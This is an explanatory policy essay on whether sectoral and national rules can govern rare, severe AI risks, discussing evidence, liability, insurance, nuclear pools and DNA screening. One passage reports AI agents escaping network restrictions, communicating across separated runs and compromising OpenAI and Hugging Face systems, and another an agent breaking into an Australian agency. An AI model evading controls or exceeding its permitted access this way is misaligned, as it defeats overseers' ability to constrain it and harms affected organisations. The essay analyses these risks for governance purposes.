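# Whether sectoral and national rules can cover rare but severe AI risks without leaving gaps

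## What are rare but severe AI risks, and which kinds of rules could cover them?

Most countries regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through authorities that already oversee one field, such as medicine, banking or energy, and through laws that apply only within their own borders. This works reasonably well for many harms. If a hospital's diagnostic software misses tumours in some group of patients, for example, a medical-device regulator is clearly responsible for responding, though it may do so badly. The regulator sets the conditions for selling such software, collects reports of failures, and can make the company correct the software or withdraw it from the market.

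Suppose instead that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products, helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. The developer, the company that built and trained the model, never offered it as laboratory equipment, and the user holds no licence that an authority could withdraw. The police can arrest the user if they learn of the plan, and health authorities can respond once people fall ill, but examining the model beforehand may be nobody's job. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers still manage such risks largely voluntarily, and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of that practice into law.

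### How rare, how severe, and on what evidence

A rare but severe risk, or tail risk, is a harm with a low probability in any one year and very large losses if it happens, such as many deaths or damage in the billions. Several US laws and bills use "catastrophic risk" for a severe risk above a stated level of deaths or damage. A low yearly probability adds up over time. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. The yearly chance of an AI disaster is unlikely to stay constant, because the models change every few months, and there is no series of past disasters from which to estimate it. Calling these risks rare is therefore a judgement, and experts disagree sharply about whether some of them are rare.

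The most important candidates for rare but severe AI risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the same failure occurring at once in many organisations. The report by Bengio and colleagues is the natural source of evidence on these risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. Its evidence ends before December 2025, which matters for two of the four risks.

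There is strong evidence that AI models can provide knowledge relevant to weapons, but much weaker evidence about how much this helps a novice. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. Uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, gave mixed results. Earlier studies, often with few participants, found little or no effect, while a later one found that models helped substantially on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Treaties and security laws make it hard for researchers to test actual weapons development, and a person with good instructions still needs equipment, materials and skill. Several developers nonetheless added safeguards to models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

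The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-backed attackers already use AI, and in November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more damaging overall, because better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks. They also knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish without human involvement. This evidence covers break-ins, theft and extortion, and a nationwide blackout is an extrapolation from it.

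Loss of control means, roughly, that an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, though laboratory tests had shown early signs of some of them. Expert opinion on loss of control ranged from "implausible" to likely enough to deserve attention, and some experts take seriously the possibility that it could lead to human extinction.

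Events in 2026 made part of that assessment out of date. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human oversight) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations. They communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses the wider definition of loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident falls short of loss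 of control in the strict sense because people did halt the agents. It does show a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developer intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, all in a working system outside the laboratory. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might occur.

Simultaneous failure is the least documented of these risks. If many hospitals, banks or utilities build on the same model, one fault could appear in all of them on the same day. Bengio and colleagues consider such correlated failures possible among agents that share a model or tools, but found little evidence from deployed systems.

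Lawmakers who want proof before they act will not find it for any of the four risks at catastrophic scale. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may be useless or harmful, while late ones may come after the damage. The UN panel gave a similar warning in July, saying that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss the chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This agreement is slightly weaker support than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. The argument is a reason not to treat the absence of past disasters as grounds for doing nothing, but it doesn't support any particular law or settle who should do what.

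### Kinds of rules, and where they apply

A sectoral rule governs one field of activity and applies to AI only when someone uses it there. The United Kingdom relies mainly on rules of this kind. A horizontal rule applies to AI in any field, but it does not necessarily address severe risks. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems in many fields, but it is aimed at discrimination against consumers and does not address risks from pathogens.

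Rules also differ in what they regulate:

- Rules on uses set conditions for what a deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product or service, may do with it. A limit on automated hiring decisions is an example.
- Rules on models require something of the model itself, such as tests for dangerous capabilities before release. They usually single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which legislators identify by the amount of computation that went into training.
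- Rules on companies place duties on the developer as an organisation, whichever model or product is at issue: to keep a plan for managing severe risks, say, or to report serious incidents.

Soft law, meaning guidance, codes and standards that are not legally binding in themselves, can address any of these. The safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025 are mostly even weaker, because they are each company's own promises.

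A rule's trigger is the fact that brings its legal duty into force, and different rules have triggers at different stages between a model's training and a harm. The first stage is training. The main training run of a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing the whole system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then uses the model internally, for testing and for its own work. Next, it releases the model to other people, either through its own servers or as open weights, which are files that anyone can download and that the developer cannot recall. In deployment, a deployer builds the model into something that people use.

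| Stage | Rules that can apply | Typical trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rules on models and on companies | A training run above a computation threshold |
| Internal use | Mainly rules on companies | The developer's size, or a model's measured capabilities |
| Release | Rules on models | The developer offers the model to others |
| Deployment | Sectoral rules; horizontal rules on uses | A sale or use in a regulated field |
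| Harm | Liability, criminal law, duties to report | An injury, a data breach, a crime |

No sectoral rule in this table applies to the pathogen case, because the user is questioning an ordinary chatbot and nobody deploys anything in a regulated field. Only duties on the model or its developer could apply before the harm. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the harm came during training and evaluation, so rules that begin at sale or release would have imposed no duty on OpenAI at that point. The diagnostic software, by contrast, is regulated at deployment, which is early enough because it poses hardly any danger before then.

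Curl and Rozenshtein give a reason not to always apply rules as early as possible: interventions further upstream are blunter. They divide the industry into seven groups of actors, from chip designers, cloud providers, data suppliers and model developers to deployers, platforms and end users. Restricting what a model may answer about viruses affects vaccine researchers as well as poisoners, whereas a rule for one kind of laboratory can treat the two differently. Curl and Rozenshtein advise identifying the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. That may well be the software maker or the hospital for a missed tumour, while for a pathogen it could be the model's developer or the firm that sells synthetic DNA, which is not an AI company.

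### Gaps and overlaps

A gap is a harm, an actor or a stage of development for which no authority has both a duty to act and the power to act before the harm. Criminal law and liability suits do not close a gap by themselves, since courts mostly act after the harm, although the prospect of a penalty may deter. Power without a duty to act does not close a gap either. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. Anthropic, another developer, had earlier been asked, in a directive, to restrict access to two of its models over concerns about their cyber capabilities. Officials can evidently intervene at release, before any harm, but a request works only while the company agrees to it,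 and it does not oblige officials to assess the next model.

Read strictly, the definition covers only what the statutes provide. People are just as exposed when a power exists but nobody uses it, or nobody knows there is a reason to use it, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of gap.

A gap in law exists where no authority has the power to regulate a risk. A medical-device regulator, for instance, typically has no power over a company that trains a general-purpose model and makes no medical claims for it. Only a legislature, or a court that reads an old statute broadly, can close such a gap.

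A gap in practice occurs when an authority has a power but does not use it. For example, an energy regulator might be allowed to question utilities about any supplier, but never have asked how many of them depend on the same AI model. It may lack the staff, or assume that a cybersecurity agency is asking. New legislation would add little in that case, but funding or a clear instruction might help more.

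A gap in knowledge is harder to close, because nobody who could act can see the risk. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about the systems developers use internally. The UN panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, which would be true even if every regulator had ample powers at home. A case from Australia may be an example. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, the Australian prime minister announced in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government agency in June. The public learned of the break-in about three months after it happened, but the announcement does not establish when Australian officials first knew, so the case may not show a gap in their knowledge. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are even easier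 to overlook because they leave no victim to complain.

Overlap is the opposite of a gap: two or more authorities have power over both the same actor and the same risk. A privacy authority that examines a bank's handling of customer data does not overlap with a banking supervisor that examines its solvency, because the risks are different. The supervisor does overlap with a national cybersecurity agency if both can order the bank to secure its AI systems against attack. Overlapping legal powers can also hide a gap in practice, when each authority leaves the matter to the other.

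A country that relies on sectoral and national rules therefore faces three important questions. Are those rules, with the powers and knowledge that authorities actually have, enough to cover the four severe risks? Where mandates overlap, does a second authority catch what the first one missed, or does it mainly add cost? And since people in one country can use a model that a company trained in another, are other countries adopting comparable rules? Federal countries face a version of the last question at home, because federal law may override state law, which is known as preemption. Preemption can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them.

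## Why do rare, severe harms escape ordinary regulation and liability?

Safety regulators learn mostly from accidents. An aircraft crashes, investigators find the cracked part, and the aviation authority orders airlines to replace it throughout the fleet. Liability works similarly, because other firms learn from each award of damages what carelessness costs. Rare, severe harms escape both methods because they happen too seldom to study and are too large for anyone to pay for.

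### What quiet years show

A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 26 per cent chance of happening within thirty years. An official could work a thirty-year career under that risk and would probably never see the disaster.

Suppose thirty years have passed without a disaster. Statisticians usually reject a yearly probability p if it would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 9.5 per cent, so the record excludes only higher yearly probabilities at 95 per cent confidence. Excluding 1 per cent would take about 300 years without a disaster, and excluding 0.1 per cent about 3,000. The thirty-year record also does little to distinguish between these smaller probabilities. Officials who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should still give the higher figure a 43 per cent chance.

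These calculations assume that years are independent and that the yearly probability is constant, which doesn't hold when models change. A year without severe harm in 2023 is evidence about that year's models and how people used them, but a new model with new abilities has a record of only a few months. The risk may also fall if developers fix faults as they find them. Either way, older years are weaker evidence about today's risk than the formula implies. Near misses would add to the data if people reported them.

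People tend to learn from disasters abruptly. Before September 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars barely changed that. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold.

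### Expected loss and its limits

An alternative to waiting is to multiply the size of a loss by its probability. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to that much. Richard Posner, a US judge and legal scholar, applied this reasoning to human extinction in *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the loss at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative, so even a yearly chance of one in ten million would justify spending $60 million a year.

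The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that expected-loss calculations can fail when losses have fat tails, meaning that probabilities shrink only slowly as losses grow. Suppose a loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion then add as much to the expected loss as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount again, so the total grows without limit.

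Weitzman's own argument concerns welfare rather than dollars. People have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, and their uncertainty about that spread makes extreme outcomes more probable in their estimates. In the formulas economists commonly use, the value of an extra unit of consumption also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected benefit of avoiding a catastrophe infinite. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the loss, but that answer depends heavily on the cap.

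William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special conditions. Taken literally, it would also oblige society to spend without limit on any number of tiny risks. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), limited how valuable the last units of consumption can become. With that limit, the infinity disappears, and a fat tail no longer necessarily justifies more spending than a thin one.

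I think these replies succeed against the infinity.

Even a finite calculation may draw most of its value from outcomes nobody has observed. For AI, where no physical model constrains the estimates as it does for the climate, this is a reason to examine the extreme cases, but it doesn't provide a way to quantify them.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned against both ignoring the worst case and focusing on it regardless of its probability. He rejected the strong precautionary principle, which treats a possible harm as enough to justify regulation, because regulation also creates risks. Where officials can estimate probabilities, he wanted them to use expected losses and add a margin for catastrophe, much as a household pays more for insurance than it expects to claim. Where they cannot, he would sometimes let them choose the option with the least bad worst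 outcome, if the burdens of doing so are tolerable. Posner was more willing to keep calculating with guessed probabilities.

### The firm that cannot pay

Even a firm that estimates its risks well has little financial reason to reduce them if it would bear only a small part of the loss. The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when firms understand their risks better than officials do, and it costs less to administer because courts act only when someone sues. The case for regulation is stronger when a firm could not pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a suit.

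For frontier AI these considerations conflict. Developers know far more about their models than any authority does, but a disaster could exceed their assets, and victims might never trace it to them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that prevention is worth more when a harm is fast or irreversible, and that under liability victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation. Shavell saw no need to choose between liability and regulation, since each can cover some of the other's weaknesses.

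A firm is judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes. A firm worth $10 billion with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm creates an expected harm of 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. The firm cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. Other people bear the remaining 99 per cent of the expected harm.

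Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A safety programme that cost $50 million a year and halved that probability would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the firm only $5 million. A measure that reduced the harm to $100 billion would save the firm nothing, because it would go bankrupt in either case. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a company whose system kills a million people, since additional deaths have no effect on its finances once it is bankrupt. A firm near insolvency does have a small added incentive to take precautions, because it pays for them partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect. Trout, following Shavell, notes that this effect weakens as the probability of harm falls, so it does little for tail risks.

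The leading developers are worth much more than $10 billion. In early 2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially, while many start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. A sale of employees' shares that October valued it at $500 billion. But a high valuation doesn't guarantee that a developer could compensate victims, because much of a young developer's value lies in its staff and algorithms, and that value could collapse after a disaster, just when the claims arrive.

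Trout came to doubt that developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause is the main problem. His instinct is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and the weak commercial return on research into rare disasters. If this partly intuitive view is right, ensuring that developers can pay would not by itself make them careful.

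Noema's proposed remedy is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Law professor Gabriel Weil worked out a version in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would charge the developer for the disaster it risked, while the developer could still pay. But this works only if a smaller accident comes first and a victim sues. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would be far too little when a small harm came with an enormous risk.

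### Negligence standards and compulsory insurance

Under negligence law, a claimant must show that the firm took less than reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary frameworks, mainly the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, can help courts decide what is reasonable for AI. A firm that follows industry practice can still be found negligent. In 1932, tugboats commonly had no working radio receiver, but a US court still found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

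Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed the test as a formula: a firm should take a precaution if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm times the size of the harm. Under this test, the firm worth $10 billion should spend up to $1 billion a year to remove its risk. But a court would have to estimate the probability, and it could still collect only $10 billion. Trout observes that courts in practice tend to compare a firm with the best practice in its industry, which gives the industry a reason to keep that standard low. Voluntary frameworks can therefore clarify the duty without giving a judgment-proof firm much more reason to meet it.

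Under strict liability, a firm pays whether or not it was careless, which removes the argument about reasonable care. But Mark Geistfeld warns, in an abstract reposted by LexBlog, that it would make consumers pay twice, through higher prices, for injuries their health insurance already covers. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

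Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly. Through annual premiums, the firm pays for some of the expected harm in advance, and it can lower those premiums by becoming safer. The law has to require insurance because a firm has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) stress that insurance also depends on liability, since without it the insurer has little to cover.

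Insurance pays victims only up to the limit of the policy. If the $10 billion firm added $20 billion of cover, the expected payment to victims would rise from $10 million to $30 million a year, against expected harm of $1 billion. One disaster of the size in the example would use up nearly all the surplus of US property and casualty insurers, which is the capital they could use to meet unexpected claims and totals about $1.1 trillion.

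Insurance can still be worthwhile if insurers make the disaster less likely. It can also do the opposite, because a firm with cover has less reason to be careful, an effect that economists call moral hazard. Trout finds that insurers reduce harm overall only when two things are true: something already makes firms too careless, and the insurers have both the means and the incentive to correct it. His conditions are roughly these:

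| | Insurers tend to reduce harm | Insurers tend not to |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders | Small, frequent harms; harms that emerge decades later |
| Policyholders | A few large firms | Many consumers or small firms |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual owned by its policyholders | A captive, which insures only its parent company |
| Market | Usually one insurer or very few | Many insurers undercutting one another |
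| Liability | Clear and strict | Unsettled, or easy to avoid with good lawyers |
| State of knowledge | A recognised hazard of uncertain size | A hazard nobody has considered |

Environmental insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout cites, cover for routine pollution sometimes made matters worse, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. But he relies mostly on theory and calls his review of the empirical work cursory. He also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

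Existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude losses from radiological harm or the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore proposes that governments require a handful of frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The policies could not contain those exclusions or come from captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so governments would have to press developers to form a mutual insurer or force insurers to share the risk.

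Schwarcz and Wolff are much more sceptical, based on evidence from cyber insurance. Insurers lacked data because companies rarely had to report attacks. The insurers judged clients' security by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its defences often paid no less for cover. Lawyers the insurers supplied sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case the record came up in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, reducing their clients' liability more than the danger.

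The same market provides a counter-example. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, a login check that needs more than a password, standard practice. Trout adds that cyber insurers stayed profitable through large attacks. This shows that they can protect themselves, partly by excluding catastrophes, but not that they make catastrophes less likely. The multi-factor example is better evidence, but it concerns a known safeguard that insurers can demand, and nobody has an equivalent for loss of control.

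Insurance is designed for accidents, and Trout accepts that insurers have more difficulty reducing deliberate misuse. Insurance is therefore better suited to loss of control or simultaneous failure than to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Nuclear liability pools

Civil nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a technology against disaster. US utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act placed liability on a defined party, required insurance, capped what the industry would owe and provided government funds for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

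The nuclear insurance pool behaves somewhat like a regulator. Its engineers inspect plants and add surcharges where they find weaknesses, and their ratings agree reasonably well with those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The pool may also have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1975 government study estimated that an accident would seriously damage a reactor core once in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one in 400, and Trout reports that a later analysis of operating history found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Premiums include a margin for uncertainty and profit, so the 1981 figure probably overstates the risk insurers assumed, but their actual estimate could have been well below one in 400 and still far above the government's.

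This precedent does not show that insurance would work in place of regulation, because American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants that already need a federal licence. The comparison with AI is also limited because reactors stay in one place, while anyone can copy an open-weight model. After inflation, the pool's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself, so victims or taxpayers bear the losses above the cap. Trout thinks a high enough cap would weaken developers' caution only slightly, and suggests elsewhere that the government charge them for the backstop according to their risk. That would reduce the subsidy, but officials would again need an estimate of the probability of severe harm.

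### Can an unmeasurable risk justify any rule?

Sceptics object that if nobody can measure the probability of a harm and the imagined loss has no upper limit, the expected loss can be large enough to justify any rule. It could justify both a ban on frontier models in case one causes a pandemic and a subsidy for them in case one prevents it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a related objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI are based on neither a record of comparable events nor an accepted theory, and that governments should not treat them as measurements.

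The objection holds against anyone who multiplies a guess by an enormous number. Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis is somewhat more disciplined, because it starts with the cost of the rule and works back to the probability that would justify it. A rule that costs $200 million a year to prevent a $1 trillion loss breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by 0.02 percentage points. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the rule must remove a fifth of it, which a good rule might do. A rule that costs $20 billion a year could not break even, because it would have to remove 2 percentage points, twenty times the whole risk.

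Officials should repeat the test with much lower probabilities because the nuclear estimates were so far apart. If the risk were fifty times smaller, eliminating it would be worth only $20 million a year, and the $200 million rule would fail too. Its supporters would then have to defend the higher estimate openly. They should also have to name the steps that lead to the harm and which one the rule would interrupt. For example, researchers can test whether a safeguard stops a model from giving laboratory instructions, even though they cannot measure the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. The costs must include what the rule delays or prevents, such as vaccine research.

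This test favours cheap rules that produce information, because a small reduction in risk is enough to justify their cost and the information improves the next estimate. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that compulsory reporting of cyberattacks could have begun twenty years earlier if US regulators had not left the job to the private sector. Insurers and governments, they argue, would now know much more about which defences work.

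## What can existing sector regulators do about severe AI risks?

Sector regulators can issue many inexpensive rules for gathering information about AI risks without waiting for new legislation. They already have inspectors, registers of the firms they oversee and powers to demand documents. A new AI authority would need years to build the same resources, and its staff would still have to learn how a bank or a reactor works.

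### How a supervisor extends an old duty to AI

A company that wants to take deposits in the UK needs permission from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. To keep that permission, it must meet ongoing duties, including keeping important services such as payments running. This duty applies whatever technology the bank uses, so if the bank puts an AI model into its payment system, the model is covered from the first day.

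TSB, a British bank, is one example of how this works when something fails. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, which broke down. Many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. In 2022 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat their customers, fined TSB £48.65 million. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. A supplier had built the platform, but the regulators held the bank responsible for managing that supplier. They would presumably treat a bank that bought a faulty AI model the same way.

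Those fines came more than four years after the failure, which is too late for a severe harm. Since March 2022, UK banks have also had to decide how long each important service could be down before the harm became intolerable, and to test whether they could stay within that limit. A supervisor can therefore find a weakness before it causes a failure. But the tests use "severe but plausible" scenarios, and a bank might argue that the simultaneous failure of every product built on one AI model is not plausible.

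Supervisors use guidance to explain how existing duties apply to AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found such guidance for financial firms in the UK, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. For instance, the Emirati central bank wants licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. None of this guidance creates a statutory duty, but Schwab and colleagues argue that it still carries weight because the supervisor already knows the firm, talks to it routinely and has a mandate to prevent the harm in question.

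Nuclear regulation is stricter because the operator has to show that its plans are safe before it acts on them. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses each site and attaches 36 standard conditions. The operator must write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the plant is safe, and revise it before making a significant change. ONR also publishes targets for tail risk. Accidents that kill 100 or more people should happen at a site less than once in 100,000 years, and ideally less than once in 10 million.

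A nuclear operator cannot show from its accident record that a severe accident is sufficiently unlikely. Engineers instead estimate how often a fault begins and how often each safeguard fails, and multiply these figures. Suppose a cooling fault occurs once in 100 years and two separate protection systems each fail once in 1,000 demands. The chance that everything fails in a given year is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 100 million. This calculation is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If both relied on the same AI model, and its errors disabled both at once, the chance would be 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher. Nuclear inspectors routinely look for shared causes of failure, so they already have a method for one form of simultaneous AI failure. But engineers have no accepted way to calculate how often a neural network will fail, so an operator that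 wanted to rely on one would struggle to show that its plant was safe enough.

ONR also acts before harm occurs. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield, the company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 after ONR prosecuted it for four years of poor cybersecurity. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The fine was small for a site that costs over £2 billion a year to run, but a public conviction probably hurts a company that needs its regulator's permission for nearly everything it does.

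### Controlling the means of harm

ONR has no power over the company that trained an attacker's AI model, but it can make the attack harder whichever model the attacker has. Some controls do this by restricting a material the attacker needs. A person with instructions for making a dangerous virus still has to obtain its genetic material, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply it. They compare each ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and decline or report suspicious orders. Screening works the same way whether the instructions came from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook, and it doesn't restrict what vaccine researchers can ask a model.

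The weakness of screening nucleic acid orders is that a buyer needs only one careless supplier. Biosecurity researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested this in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024) by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers. Thirty-six of them filled the order. Even much better screening leaves a considerable risk if some firms don't take part. If 95 per cent of providers would catch a dangerous order and a buyer tries ten at random, the chance that at least one supplies it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A buyer who looks for lax providers would have a better chance, although each refusal could alert the police if providers report it.

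AI can weaken the screening itself. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work as toxins. Screening software therefore needs continual updates, as antivirus software does, and someone has to make sure that every provider installs them.

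As of early 2026, no regulator in the US or most other countries could require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. Under a US framework of April 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make screening compulsory. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in its Biotech Act in December 2025, while in the UK screening is voluntary under guidance issued in October 2024. No US agency licenses DNA synthesis companies as such, so none has the supervisory relationship with them that gives banking guidance its weight. Congress would have to create that relationship, but it could do so without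 writing rules about AI models.

### British and Australian policy

The UK has made existing regulators the basis of its national AI policy. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, asked them to apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
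- contestability and redress

The principles had no statutory force. The government decided against a new AI regulator because it expected one to cause confusion and conflict with existing regulators. It wanted to regulate how AI is used, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Software that detects superficial scratches on machinery poses little risk even in critical infrastructure, and a clothing shop's chatbot needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. The government also wanted regulators to weigh what would be lost by not using AI, for example in healthcare.

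The white paper acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. Some regulators doubted that they had the legal basis to apply the principles, and the UK government accepted that certain AI risks might not fall clearly within any regulator's remit. It gave self-driving cars as an example. British road safety law worked by licensing human drivers, so it had no good way to deal with software that drives. Parliament closed that gap with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which shows that a legislature can repair one sector's rules without a general AI law. But the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had begun reviewing the subject in 2018, and six years is a long time when leading AI models change every few months.

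The white paper assigned "high impact but low probability" risks to a central function inside government, rather than leaving them to sector regulators. This function would monitor the risks and suggest remedies. The paper's examples were existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most work) and AI biosecurity risks. So even the government most committed to the sectoral approach expected to need more than sector regulators for the most extreme cases.

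A year later, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper, went further and made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose models. Sector regulators would still set the rules for how AI is used, and would get £10 million to improve their AI skills. The government thought that every country would eventually need legislation, but that acting before it understood the risks would do harm. It said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

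The UK's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models in its first King's Speech, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. That would be a much larger change than the 2024 proposal, which added duties for a few developers and otherwise kept the sectoral system as it was. The committee's concerns also extend beyond catastrophic risks, so a government could accept its analysis and still produce a bill that does little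 about rare but severe ones.

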